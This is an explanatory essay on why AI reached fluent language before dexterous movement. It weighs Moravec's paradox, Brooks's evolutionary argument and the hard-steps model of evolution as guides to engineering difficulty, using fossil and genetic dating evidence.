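# Why AI mastered language before movement, and what that says about evolution as a guide to difficulty

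## Two orders of arrival and the puzzle they pose

Artificial intelligence and animal evolution produced some of the same abilities in nearly opposite orders. Since the early 2020s, large language models have written fluent prose, translated between languages and answered questions on most subjects. Engineers train these neural networks to predict text, and usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Over the same period, robots have had trouble with ordinary household objects. Most people can fold a shirt or get one jar out of a crowded cupboard without thinking, but a robot in an unfamiliar house may well fail at both.

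Animals came to these abilities in the opposite order. They could sense their surroundings and move about more than 500 million years ago, while language is at most a few million years old and probably much younger. In the 1980s the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks argued from this history that older abilities are harder to build. They wanted to explain why the machines of their day did well at tests and board games but badly at the perception and movement of a one-year-old, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. Whether evolutionary time is a guide to what is hard to build depends partly on the dates and partly on what we infer from them.

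### What evolved when

Current estimates for the main events are roughly these:

| Event | Estimated date | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | 590 to 540 million years ago | Some estimates go back beyond 635 million |
| Common ancestor of living vertebrates | 525 to 495 million years ago | The oldest known vertebrate fossils are about 518 million years old |
| Grasping primate hands | At least 56 million years ago | Genetic dates for the ancestor of living primates run from 67 to 78 million |
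| Human-chimpanzee split | 8.7 to 5.5 million years ago | Recent genetic studies disagree |
| Language | Mostly between 50,000 and 500,000 years ago | Some researchers allow for millions of years |
| Writing | A little over 5,000 years ago | Small by comparison |

The oldest dates come largely from molecular clocks. Biologists count the genetic differences between living groups and use fossils of known age to convert the count into years, so the estimates depend on those fossils. Most earlier clock studies placed the first animals before 635 million years ago, long before any undisputed animal fossil. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, redid the calculation after geologists assigned younger ages to two fossil beds that preserve algae in fine detail but contain no convincing animals. They estimated that animals originated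 613 to 593 million years ago, and that the Eumetazoa, which includes nearly all animals except sponges, originated 591 to 578 million years ago.

That second figure matters because, on the prevailing view that *Five Breakthroughs* reports, the first neurons appeared in the common ancestor of the Eumetazoa, as a diffuse net without a brain. The timing is not settled. According to *Moving and sensing without input and output*, nervous systems may have existed before 635 million years ago in animals too small to leave fossils, or they may have evolved much later, close to the start of the Cambrian, and more than once. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* favours a date not long before the Cambrian, which began about 539 million years ago.

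Evidence of what these animals could do is firmer. Burrows from 565 million years ago may be the first traces of locomotion, according to Carlisle and colleagues, although what made them is disputed. By about 518 million years ago, some vertebrates could probably form images. Lei, Zhang and colleagues found pigment and what they interpret as a lens in two small organs between the main eyes of the earliest known fossil vertebrates, and concluded that these animals probably saw with four eyes (*Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period*, 2026). Sensorimotor competence, the ability to perceive surroundings and move or act in them in real time, is therefore at least half a billion years old in some form.

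Hands are far younger. *Completing a molecular timetree of primates* (Craig, Hedges and Kumar, 2024) dates the common ancestor of living primates to 71.3 million years ago, near the bottom of the range in earlier papers, and *Modeling the effects of climate risk on primates globally* gives 66.9 million. *Hands of Early Primates*, by Boyer, Yapuncich and colleagues, dates the first fossils of modern-type primates to 55.8 million years ago. The traits that early primates shared included a thumb and big toe set apart from the other digits, with nails in place of claws, according to *Kinematics and morphological correlates of descent strategies in arboreal mammals* (Toussaint, Youlatos and Nyakatura, 2026). Such a hand can grip a branch, but an opposable thumb, which rotates to face the fingertips, is a separate trait. The anatomist John Napier argued in 1961 that only Old World monkeys, apes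 and humans have one. Boyer and colleagues find his account too simple, since capuchin monkeys manage an effective precision grip without it, but they note that specialists rarely count the opposable thumb among the traits of the first primates.

The human hand also kept changing. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, compared the hand bones and brain sizes of 95 living and fossil primate species. Species with longer thumbs, relative to their fingers, tended to have larger brains. Nearly all the hominins in the sample (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) had much longer thumbs than their finger length would predict, and brain size accounted for almost all of the excess. Baker and colleagues infer from this that fine handling requires extra neural tissue. Thumb length is only a stand-in for skill, though in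 41 species they found it correlated with a biomechanical measure of how freely the thumb and index finger can move a small object. If they are right, dexterous manipulation, the skilled handling of varied objects with hands or grippers, reached its human form within the last several million years, building on a much older base. Seeing and moving would then be ancient, gripping fairly old, and human handling partly new, which makes a simple contrast between ancient hands and recent language misleading.

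Two recent genetic estimates of when humans and chimpanzees split do not overlap. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) gives 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier genome-based estimates and got 8.0 million, with a range of 7.3 to 8.7 million. It excluded every estimate younger than 4.4 million years, because widely accepted hominin fossils are that old. This exclusion can only raise the average, but the paper's weighting favours studies with small stated errors, which tend to give younger dates. Fossils of *Sahelanthropus*, a probable hominin about 7.2 million years old, fit the older estimate better. The disagreement hardly matters for a comparison with the age of eyes.

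Estimates for the age of language vary proportionally much more. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, describe an older consensus of 50,000 to 150,000 years but consider hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps millions, more plausible. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argued for about half a million years, reasoning that Neanderthals also had language. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, instead estimated the latest possible date. Every living population has language, so the capacity must predate the first known division of the human population, which they put at 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The 15 genetic studies behind that figure give limits ranging from 53,000 to 210,000 years.

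The estimated dates differ partly because researchers use the word "language" for different things. Arnon and colleagues treat it as a combination of several capacities with separate histories, including the ability to learn new vocal sounds, the structure that relates words to one another, and the drive to share information. A researcher who dates the whole combination will get a more recent date than one who dates only one of the capacities.

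### From dates to difficulty

An ability's age is how long ago it appeared. Its step duration is how long it took to evolve once its prerequisites were in place. Forecasters can easily confuse the two because language is young and apparently evolved quickly. But an ability could be young and still have a long step duration, if its prerequisites were in place long before it appeared.

Step durations are also harder to establish than ages, because there is no agreed list of prerequisites. If the first nervous systems supplied what vertebrate eyes needed, and Carlisle and colleagues' dates are right, image-forming eyes took roughly 60 to 73 million years to evolve, or somewhat less if they existed before the oldest known fossils. If the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had everything necessary for language, that step took less than 9 million years, even on the oldest date for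 the split. Miyagawa and colleagues instead suppose that a "language-ready" brain came only with anatomically modern humans, about 230,000 years ago. On their dates, the capacity for language followed within about 95,000 years. The choice of starting point changes the estimate for language about ninetyfold, but even the longer estimate is several times shorter than the one for eyes.

Forecasters want to know engineering difficulty, or how much research, data, computation and hardware people need to reproduce an ability in a machine. Evolutionary dates might reveal evolutionary improbability, or how unlikely natural selection was to produce the ability in the time available. Forecasting engineering difficulty from how long an evolutionary step took therefore requires two inferences, from time to improbability and from improbability to engineering difficulty, and either can be wrong. Later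 work on "hard steps" challenged the first inference by showing that the time a step took may not reflect how unlikely it was.

How often an ability evolved, like how long it took to evolve, is evidence of how improbable it was. Arnon and colleagues note that some birds, bats, whales, seals and elephants can learn new vocal sounds, as humans can, which suggests that selection can produce this ability fairly readily. Full language is known only in humans. Language therefore looks improbable when judged by its number of independent origins but easy when judged by its step duration, so anyone who infers difficulty from the evolutionary record has to say which measure to trust.

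### Two inferences from one record

People often say that AI acquired its abilities in an "inverted order". The phrase conflates two inferences from evolutionary history that lead to opposite predictions about language.

According to the duration rule, the longer an ability took to evolve, the harder it is to engineer. Language evolved faster than animal sight and movement, so it should be easier to build. Given comparable effort on both, someone who trusted the rule would expect fluent machines before agile ones.

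The other is the prerequisite claim, which holds that a machine needs the abilities that evolved earlier before it can acquire later ones. If so, machines should master language after perception and movement, however quickly language evolved. Biology gives this claim some appeal. Arnon and colleagues review the evidence on *FOXP2*, a gene whose disruption disturbs the sequencing of mouth and face movements in human speech. Fish, reptiles and birds have versions of the same gene. Mice that carry a human speech-disorder variant learn motor skills poorly, and young zebra finches learn their songs less well when experimenters reduce the gene's activity in one part of the brain. Speech seems to reuse older mechanisms for learning movements. Even *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, which defends a recent and rapid origin, suggests that the new capacity was linked to perceptual and motor mechanisms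 that may already have existed.

This is evidence about descent, though. Natural selection could only modify existing animals, all of which had bodies to run, but engineers don't have that constraint. Language models became fluent without bodies in the decade or so up to 2023, which counted both for the duration rule and against the prerequisite claim. Someone who concludes that AI went backwards, and that evolution is therefore no guide to difficulty, has a good argument against the prerequisite claim but not against the duration rule.

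The evidence is a stronger test of the prerequisite claim than of the duration rule. If the prerequisite claim is right, a machine needs the earlier abilities, so one fluent machine without them is enough to refute it, provided that the machine is really using language. The duration rule describes only a tendency, and the arrival of language before dexterous manipulation supports it weakly, because a coin toss would rank two abilities correctly half the time.

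The duration rule is also harder to apply to a machine with no body. A step's duration is counted from the point when its prerequisites were in place, so the short step to language suggests that language was a small addition to an animal that could already see, move, handle things and live in groups. Strictly applied, the rule predicts that language would be easy to add to a robot that could do all this, but engineers did not get to language that way. Language models instead fit a looser version of the rule, in which anything that evolved quickly is easy to build from any starting point. It is not obvious why that should be true, since a small addition to an ape might be an enormous one to a machine that starts with none of the ape's abilities.

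"Language first" is shorthand for saying that machines became fluent before they could handle objects well. Arithmetic and chess came before language. Mechanical calculators date from the seventeenth century, and electronic computers surpassed humans at arithmetic in the 1940s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a quarter of a century before chatbots became widely fluent. Arithmetic and chess also fit awkwardly into the comparison with evolution because, like writing, they are cultural inventions. People learn them with brains that natural selection shaped for other purposes, so neither has a step duration in the biological sense, and the duration rule, taken strictly, does not apply to them.

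## 1948 to 1994: the case that older abilities are harder to build

The prerequisite claim is older than the field of artificial intelligence. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing weighed two ways of making a machine think in "Intelligent Machinery", a report that stayed unpublished in his lifetime. One was to replace every part of a person with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, "handling servo-mechanisms" and an electronic brain. The machine would then have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way, but much too slow and impractical. He preferred to start with a brain that had little or no body, and he listed five fields it might work in: games such as chess, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

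Turing wrote that learning a language would be the most impressive of the five because it is the most human. But he doubted that a machine of this kind could do it, since it seemed to "depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". His doubt came from a guess about what a learner needs, not from evolution, and he soon softened it. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that a pupil can learn without eyes as long as pupil and teacher can communicate in both directions. He still ended that paper undecided about whether to start with chess or to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English, and he thought researchers should try both.

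### What the machines of the 1970s could do

A generation later, Moravec (1976) surveyed existing programs in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he updated in 1978. He concluded that the hardest tasks to automate were those "humans do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning". Arthur Samuel's checkers program occasionally beat champions, and a chess program from Northwestern University had won the 1977 Minnesota Open against strong amateurs. Mathlab, developed over ten years at MIT, was better in many ways at symbolic algebra and calculus than most people experienced in them. Language programs could handle typed English if the grammar and vocabulary were narrow enough, and speech programs could interpret commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words. His example of success in vision was a program that could decide whether there was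 a screw on the end of a shaft.

In his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), Moravec described a camera-carrying cart at Stanford that found its own way around obstacles. It moved about a metre at a time, stopped for 10 to 15 minutes to compute, and took about five hours to cover 20 metres. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that early reasoning programs had performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

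Others had noticed the contrast before him. Newell (1983), a history of the field by Allen Newell, one of its founders, traced the idea to the decade after 1955, when researchers split into two camps. One camp worked on recognising characters, speech and images, often with networks modelled on the brain. The other wrote programs that manipulated symbols to play games, prove theorems and solve puzzles, and became the AI community. Its members thought recognition was intellectually shallow. In reaction, according to Newell, a "myth" arose that machines could easily take over higher reasoning functions but not those humans share with other animals. On that view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on. This is close to the prerequisite claim, again without any evolutionary dates. Newell's word "myth" deserves some caution, because he belonged to the problem-solving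 camp and each camp had reason to regard its own problem as the deep one.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, questions the observation itself in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), pointing out that nobody ever tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image. They also give up on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so tasks that are easy for people will seem to be hard for machines, whatever is true of tasks in general. This is a good objection to the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to Moravec's narrower comparison between board games and the perception and movement of a small child, because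 machines of the time were good at board games and bad at perception and movement, and that difference needed explaining.

### Moravec's first explanation: computing power

Moravec's first explanation was that computers were too slow, and it had little to do with how long anything took to evolve. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) based his estimate of the shortfall on the eye. The retina applies simple operations to an image, such as picking out edges or motion. The visual part of the brain is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so he estimated that it performs a thousand operations on each image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one operation. That made it 1.6 million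 times too slow, a figure he cut to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the picture.

He expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power to close the gap within about ten years. That did not happen, and in 1991 he still estimated that a whole human brain was equivalent to ten thousand Cray supercomputers.

In the 1976 paper, Moravec treated evolutionary history as a reason for optimism. Octopuses and squid have large brains and image-forming eyes that evolved separately from those of vertebrates, and he took this as a sign that intelligence "need not be so difficult to construct as is sometimes assumed". He was counting how often an ability evolved, not how long it took. By that measure vision looks fairly easy, although twelve years later he used its long history to explain why it was hard. Both readings can be right if a design is easy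 for natural selection to find but takes a lot of computation to run. The difficulty of engineering an ability depends partly on the hardware it needs, and we can infer little about that from how many times the ability evolved.

In the 1978 version of the essay, Moravec also gave a reason why biological and engineering difficulty might be related. If a designer chooses all the parts of something at once, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of parts. With 30 parts and two options for each, there are about a billion combinations. Settling ten parts at a time, in three stages, reduces that to about 3,000. Evolution also worked in stages, from cells to organs to animals, and Moravec argued that the same limits applied to it. So if an ability has evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. On this model, a long evolutionary history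 would suggest many stages or a few very large ones, and either would mean a lot of search. But Moravec drew only the weaker conclusion that engineers could match what had evolved, and did not yet rank abilities by how long they had taken to evolve.

John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, replied later that month. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that even a billion times more computing would guarantee human-level vision with the ideas then available. He also used Moravec's own numbers to argue that speed was not all that was missing. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. If Moravec had lacked only speed, he could have run the whole process on a single photograph in that time, and he had already used several times that much computer time on his research.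 Nobody could do this, because nobody knew which operations to run.

That seems right but incomplete, because faster machines also let researchers find out which operations work, as Moravec himself had argued. The later history of computer vision partly supports him. According to Narayanan, the main ideas behind the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013 dated from the 1980s, but researchers had to wait for graphics processors powerful enough to run them.

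McCarthy also remarked that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". He was objecting to the suggestion that machines should use neural networks because animals do, but the remark applies equally to judging an ability's difficulty by how long it took to evolve. If engineers can take routes that natural selection could not, an ability may be much easier to build than its evolutionary history suggests.

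### A billion years of practice

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) made the observation that became known as Moravec's paradox, that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. He attributed this to how long ago the abilities evolved. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain, he wrote, contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". Abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and he argued that it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

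Moravec's figure of a billion years is too long by current estimates, but that hardly affects the argument. More importantly, he was measuring an ability's age, not its step duration. In his account, natural selection kept improving sight and movement long after they first appeared, so an old ability is highly refined. On this view, machines look bad at seeing because they are compared with people, who are so good at it.

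Arithmetic illustrates the argument best, because people are plainly poor at it. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, but everything after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. *The Universal Robot* roughly rates the computers of its day as a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at narrow reasoning such as chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

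This argument predicts only that *human-level* sight will be harder to match than human-level algebra, not that sight of any kind will be hard to build. It also assumes that selection improved abilities at a fairly steady rate, though some surely mattered more to survival than others. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) is part of a later attempt to predict difficulty from selection pressure instead of elapsed time.

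In the same passage of *Mind Children*, Moravec makes a version of the prerequisite claim. He wrote that reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. This is hard to reconcile with his use of programs without eyes or limbs as evidence that reasoning is easy, since programs lacking that support should have reasoned poorly. Narayanan makes a similar point about STRIPS, a planning program of the 1970s that worked out, for example, how to stack blocks in a required order. Such programs did well in small worlds with fixed rules but broke down outside them. He suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn in isolation. If so, the programs of the 1970s showed only that a small part of reasoning was easy once someone had removed everything else.

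Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, explained the contrast without referring to the age of the abilities. He and his colleague Seymour Papert had spent years building a robot with a television camera and a mechanical hand that could stack children's blocks. It needed hundreds of small programs, and they found that many everyday problems were more complicated than the puzzles and games adults consider hard. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best", Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986). People notice a simple mental process that works badly more readily than a complex one that never fails. They therefore underestimate the difficulty of whatever they do without effort, and someone who plans a robot by introspection will overlook most of the work needed to build it.

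Minsky's account and Moravec's usually agree, since the oldest abilities tend to be the effortless ones. Language is an exception. It is recent, but adults understand a sentence without any sense of working it out.

### Brooks's argument, step by step

Rodney Brooks put the evolutionary case most directly in "Intelligence without Representation", which he wrote at MIT in 1987 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991. The argument runs roughly as follows, with two premises that he left unstated:

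1. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old.
2. The longer evolution took over an ability, the harder it was for evolution to produce. (Unstated.)
3. Language, problem-solving, expert knowledge and reason must therefore be "pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". That essence is the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.
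4. What was hard for evolution is hard for engineers. (Unstated.)
5. Mobility, acute vision and the skills of survival are a "necessary basis" for true intelligence.
6. Engineers should therefore build complete, simple creatures first and add to them gradually.

Premises 2 and 4 make up the duration rule. Premise 5 is the prerequisite claim, and the dates do not support it. Sight and movement evolved before language, but so did many other traits, such as the liver, and the order in which they evolved cannot show which of them language needs.

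For premise 5 Brooks relied on Moravec, whose evidence was better than a single sequence of dates. In an appendix to his thesis, Moravec observed that nearly all intelligent animals are large and mobile, while plants and animals fixed in one place have neither image-forming eyes nor complex nervous systems. Mammals, birds, and the octopus and its relatives are all mobile, and each group had separately reached a fair degree of intelligence. The octopus is especially strong evidence because its closest relatives include slow, nearly blind shellfish. This repeated pattern is evidence that mobility favours the kind of intelligence seen in crows and octopuses, but neither birds nor octopuses developed full language. Moravec also concluded only that the pressures of a mobile life "perhaps" marked "one route" to intelligent machines. Brooks treated that possible route as a necessary basis, a claim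 that failed for language once machines became fluent without bodies.

Brooks had another argument for the difficulty of perception, one that doesn't depend on evolutionary history. He complained that AI researchers gave their programs a description of the world from which a person had already removed everything hard. A program might be given the facts that people can sit on chairs and stand on them. It never had to find a chair in a picture, or work out which of the many objects that people sit on count as chairs. The researcher had already done that work, and the program got credit for the reasoning that remained. This argument explains the state of AI in the 1980s at least as well as the dates when these abilities evolved.

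His robots followed the plan in step 6. The lowest layer of control kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could detect. Each new layer ran on top of a machine that already worked. A history of the paper, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020), quotes Brooks calling this kind of accretion "a very approximate hand waving model of evolution", and it should probably be treated as no more than that.

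The cognitive scientist David Kirsh doubted that gradual additions would lead all the way to human abilities. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), a reply in the same volume of the journal, he granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. But he argued that a creature without concepts can do only so much, and that acquiring concepts multiplies its powers. If so, the last step to human thought could be large even if it took little time.

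### Does the arithmetic work?

Brooks's dates look overwhelming at first sight. On his figures the 3.5 billion years divide like this:

| Interval | Length in years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First single cells to first vertebrates | 2.95 billion | 84.3% |
| First vertebrates to first primates (120 million years ago) | 430 million | 12.3% |
| First primates to humans | 117.5 million | 3.4% |
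| Humans to the present | 2.5 million | 0.07% |

The time before humans is about 1,400 times as long as the time since, but most of it passed before any animal had eyes or muscles. Evolution in that earlier period was not developing perception and movement as a roboticist understands them. McCarthy had already questioned Moravec's similar figure of two billion years, which he thought were "mostly spent at the lower levels", perhaps even among bacteria that had not yet evolved sex.

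Brooks could reply that bacteria sense and react too, since many swim towards food by following chemical traces. But this doesn't support the duration rule. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled machines that steered towards a light, each with only two vacuum tubes. If billions of years went into sensing and reacting at that level, evolutionary time is a terrible guide to engineering difficulty. If they went into the chemistry of the cell, they don't show that sensing and reacting are hard to build, because a battery-powered robot doesn't need that chemistry.

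Counting only from the first vertebrates cuts the ratio to about 220 to 1. Even that overstates the difference, because the same animals were also evolving other things, such as immune systems, lungs and warm blood, and no one knows what share of the time went to sight or movement. Comparing the durations of individual steps is fairer. On the dates given earlier, image-forming eyes took from about 7 to more than 700 times as long as language, depending mostly on where the count for language starts. Eyes took longer either way, so Brooks's ranking of the two abilities still holds, but these durations give very little indication of how much harder one should be than the other.

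### Language on both sides of the paradox

Brooks counted language among the simple things, but others who described the same contrast between machines and children counted it among the hard ones. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up the lesson of 35 years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He listed recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question as things a four-year-old does without thinking. The first three are ancient abilities or build on them, but answering a question is only as old as language.

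Pinker had good reasons for including it. He recalled an early computer program at Harvard that found five grammatical structures for the sentence "Time flies like an arrow". In one, the sentence is an order to measure the speed of flies as one would an arrow's. In another, insects called time flies are fond of an arrow. People don't notice these readings because of what they know about time, flies and arrows, and a machine would need the same knowledge. Pinker suggested that anyone could stump an AI system by asking whether zebras wear underwear. Moravec had listed common sense reasoning as a hard task in the 1970s, alongside seeing and hearing, so on this point he was closer to Pinker than to Brooks.

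Pinker used his list to predict that machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be safe for decades. Brooks's ranking would have separated gardeners from receptionists, because a gardener's work depends on old abilities and a receptionist's largely on a recent one. Pinker grouped them because both do things that people find effortless.

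Pinker and Brooks disagreed because they had different views of how much evolution could build in a few million years. Pinker believed that natural selection had built language gradually since the human line split from that of chimpanzees several million years ago, and that this was long enough to produce something very intricate. Brooks concluded that whatever evolved over a similar period could not be very complex.

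## 1983 to 2012: why the time a step took can hide its difficulty

Brooks judged the difficulty of an evolutionary step by how long it took. That is sensible for ordinary events, since a lock that takes an hour to pick is probably harder than one that takes a minute. It is unreliable for events so improbable that they usually never happen, if we hear only about the cases in which they did. Human ancestry may include several such events. If so, the time each one took depends on how long Earth stays habitable and hardly at all on how improbable the event was.

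### Why observers might arrive late

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, started from a coincidence. Earth was nearly 5 billion years old when humans appeared, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for a total of about 10 billion years. Carter, a physicist, saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star. The average time a planet needs to produce intelligent observers could in principle be anywhere from a million to a million billion years, so it was odd that the time taken on Earth was within a factor of about two of the Sun's lifetime.

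Carter preferred to suppose that intelligent life typically takes far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts. If it typically took far less time, humans should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically took about as long as the Sun lasts, two unrelated quantities would match by luck. On Carter's assumption, almost every planet's star gives out before intelligent life evolves. On the rare planet where it evolves in time, it probably does so fairly late. He concluded that human evolution included at least one step, but probably no more than two, that was highly improbable in the time available.

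Such a link is now known as a hard step, an evolutionary step whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws and hard with only a dozen.

The reasoning depends on an observation selection effect, the bias that arises because observers exist only where every step needed to produce them has succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate it with two extreme possibilities. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. We therefore cannot tell which is true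 just from the fact that humans evolved.

Sonar is different because, as Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a planet can have observers without having bats. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so finding it is good evidence that it isn't. The same inference doesn't work for intelligence, so the fact that evolution produced both within 4 billion years doesn't show that they are about equally difficult.

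How much the selection effect matters depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand come into existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, which Carter pioneered, you should reason as if you were a random member of whatever population exists, and your existence alone is no evidence of how the coin landed. Other philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, under which your existence favours the larger population, here by a hundred to one. Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely that intelligence evolves easily as that it evolves with difficulty, because easy evolution would produce so many more observers like us. Someone who accepts the assumption can dismiss the selection effect with almost no fossil evidence. But Shulman and Bostrom note that the same assumption makes you certain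 that there are infinitely many observers like you, provided you gave that any finite chance beforehand. Anyone who thinks the selection effect can't be dismissed so quickly has to look at when the steps in evolution happened and which of them happened more than once.

### Five locks and one hour

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) used locks to show how the selection effect changes durations. Someone has one hour to open five combination locks, one after another, by trial and error and with no memory of the combinations already tried. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock is ten times as hard as the one before. We hear only about the successes, roughly one attempt in 10,000.

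| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time in successful runs (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The two easiest locks take about as long as they usually would, so anyone could rank them by their times. The two hardest take the same time, although one is ten times as hard. In a run that finished within an hour, the locks that normally need ten and 100 hours must both have opened early, because otherwise the run would have failed. Shulman and Bostrom add that a lock with an expected time of a million years would also take between 0.2 and 0.3 hours in a successful run.

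### Deriving the result

Hanson's derivation starts with n steps that must happen in order within a window of length T. Once the earlier steps have happened, step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. The wait tᵢ from that point therefore follows an exponential distribution, with probability density λᵢe^(−λᵢtᵢ).

For a hard step, λᵢT is much smaller than 1, so the exponential factor stays close to 1 throughout the window and the density is very nearly λᵢ, whatever tᵢ is. Multiplying the densities for all n steps gives about λ₁λ₂…λₙ, which doesn't contain any of the times. Success requires the waits to add up to less than T, and all combinations that meet this condition are about equally likely. The difficulties therefore determine a planet's chance of success, which is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!, but have almost no effect on how long each step took if it succeeded. Two planets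 could differ a billionfold in their chance of producing observers, and the steps would still typically have taken the same times on both if observers appeared.

This is the same as cutting a rope of length T at n random points. The cuts produce n + 1 pieces, which stand for the n waits and the time left over at the end. No piece is special, so each has an average length of T/(n + 1). The first piece is longer than some length d only if all n cuts fall beyond d, and each cut does so with probability 1 − d/T. The chance that a given hard step took at most d is therefore

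1 − (1 − d/T)ⁿ.

The same picture gives an estimate of n. If the time remaining after the last hard step is on average as long as any one step, n is roughly the time already used divided by the time that remains. In 1983, Carter thought Earth had about 5 billion years left, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut this to about one billion, because the Sun brightens as it ages, so in 2007 Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with a best fit of five, or six if life began on Mars. Larger numbers fit less well because they make intelligence on Earth look early. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, according to Shulman and Bostrom, only 21% of successful planets would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did.

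The estimate still changes as climate models change. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) recalculated how fast rock weathering will remove carbon dioxide from the air. They found that land plants might last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, which would suggest only two or three hard steps.

Evolution doesn't have a constant chance of success per year, but the result still holds under some departures from that assumption. In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson reports that the Berkeley statistician David Aldous extended it to steps whose chance of success grows steadily until they occur, and to histories that could have branched along many alternative paths.

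### What a very short step can show

A window of 5.5 billion years and four hard steps fit the shorter forecasts reasonably well, and give an average of 1.1 billion years per hard step. A step that took a billion years might normally take two billion or a trillion, so durations cannot rank hard steps by difficulty. A very short duration suggests that a step was not hard, because a hard step would seldom be so quick.

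For language, the answer depends on when the clock starts:

| Clock for language starts with | Duration | Chance that a hard step would be this quick |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomically modern humans | 95,000 years | 0.007% |
| The human-chimpanzee ancestor | 6 million years | 0.4% |
| Early primates | 60 million years | 4% |
| The common ancestor of mammals and birds | 300 million years | 20% |
| Early vertebrates | 500 million years | 32% |

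If the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had everything that language required, language almost certainly evolved too quickly to be a typical hard step. A hard step would finish within 6 million years only about 0.4% of the time. A step that takes 6 million years on average would do so 63% of the time, which is about 145 times as likely. Changing the number of steps makes little difference, since the 0.4% falls to about 0.2% with two hard steps in a window of 6.2 billion years and rises to 0.9% with eight in 5.5 billion. Language is also unlikely to have been a merely slow step, because one that takes a billion years on average would finish within 6 million only 0.6% of the time.

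These figures apply to a step chosen in advance. Someone who picks the shortest step in the whole record should expect it to be fairly short. The chance that at least one of four hard steps took less than 6 million years is 1.7%, and the chance that at least one took less than 60 million years is 16%.

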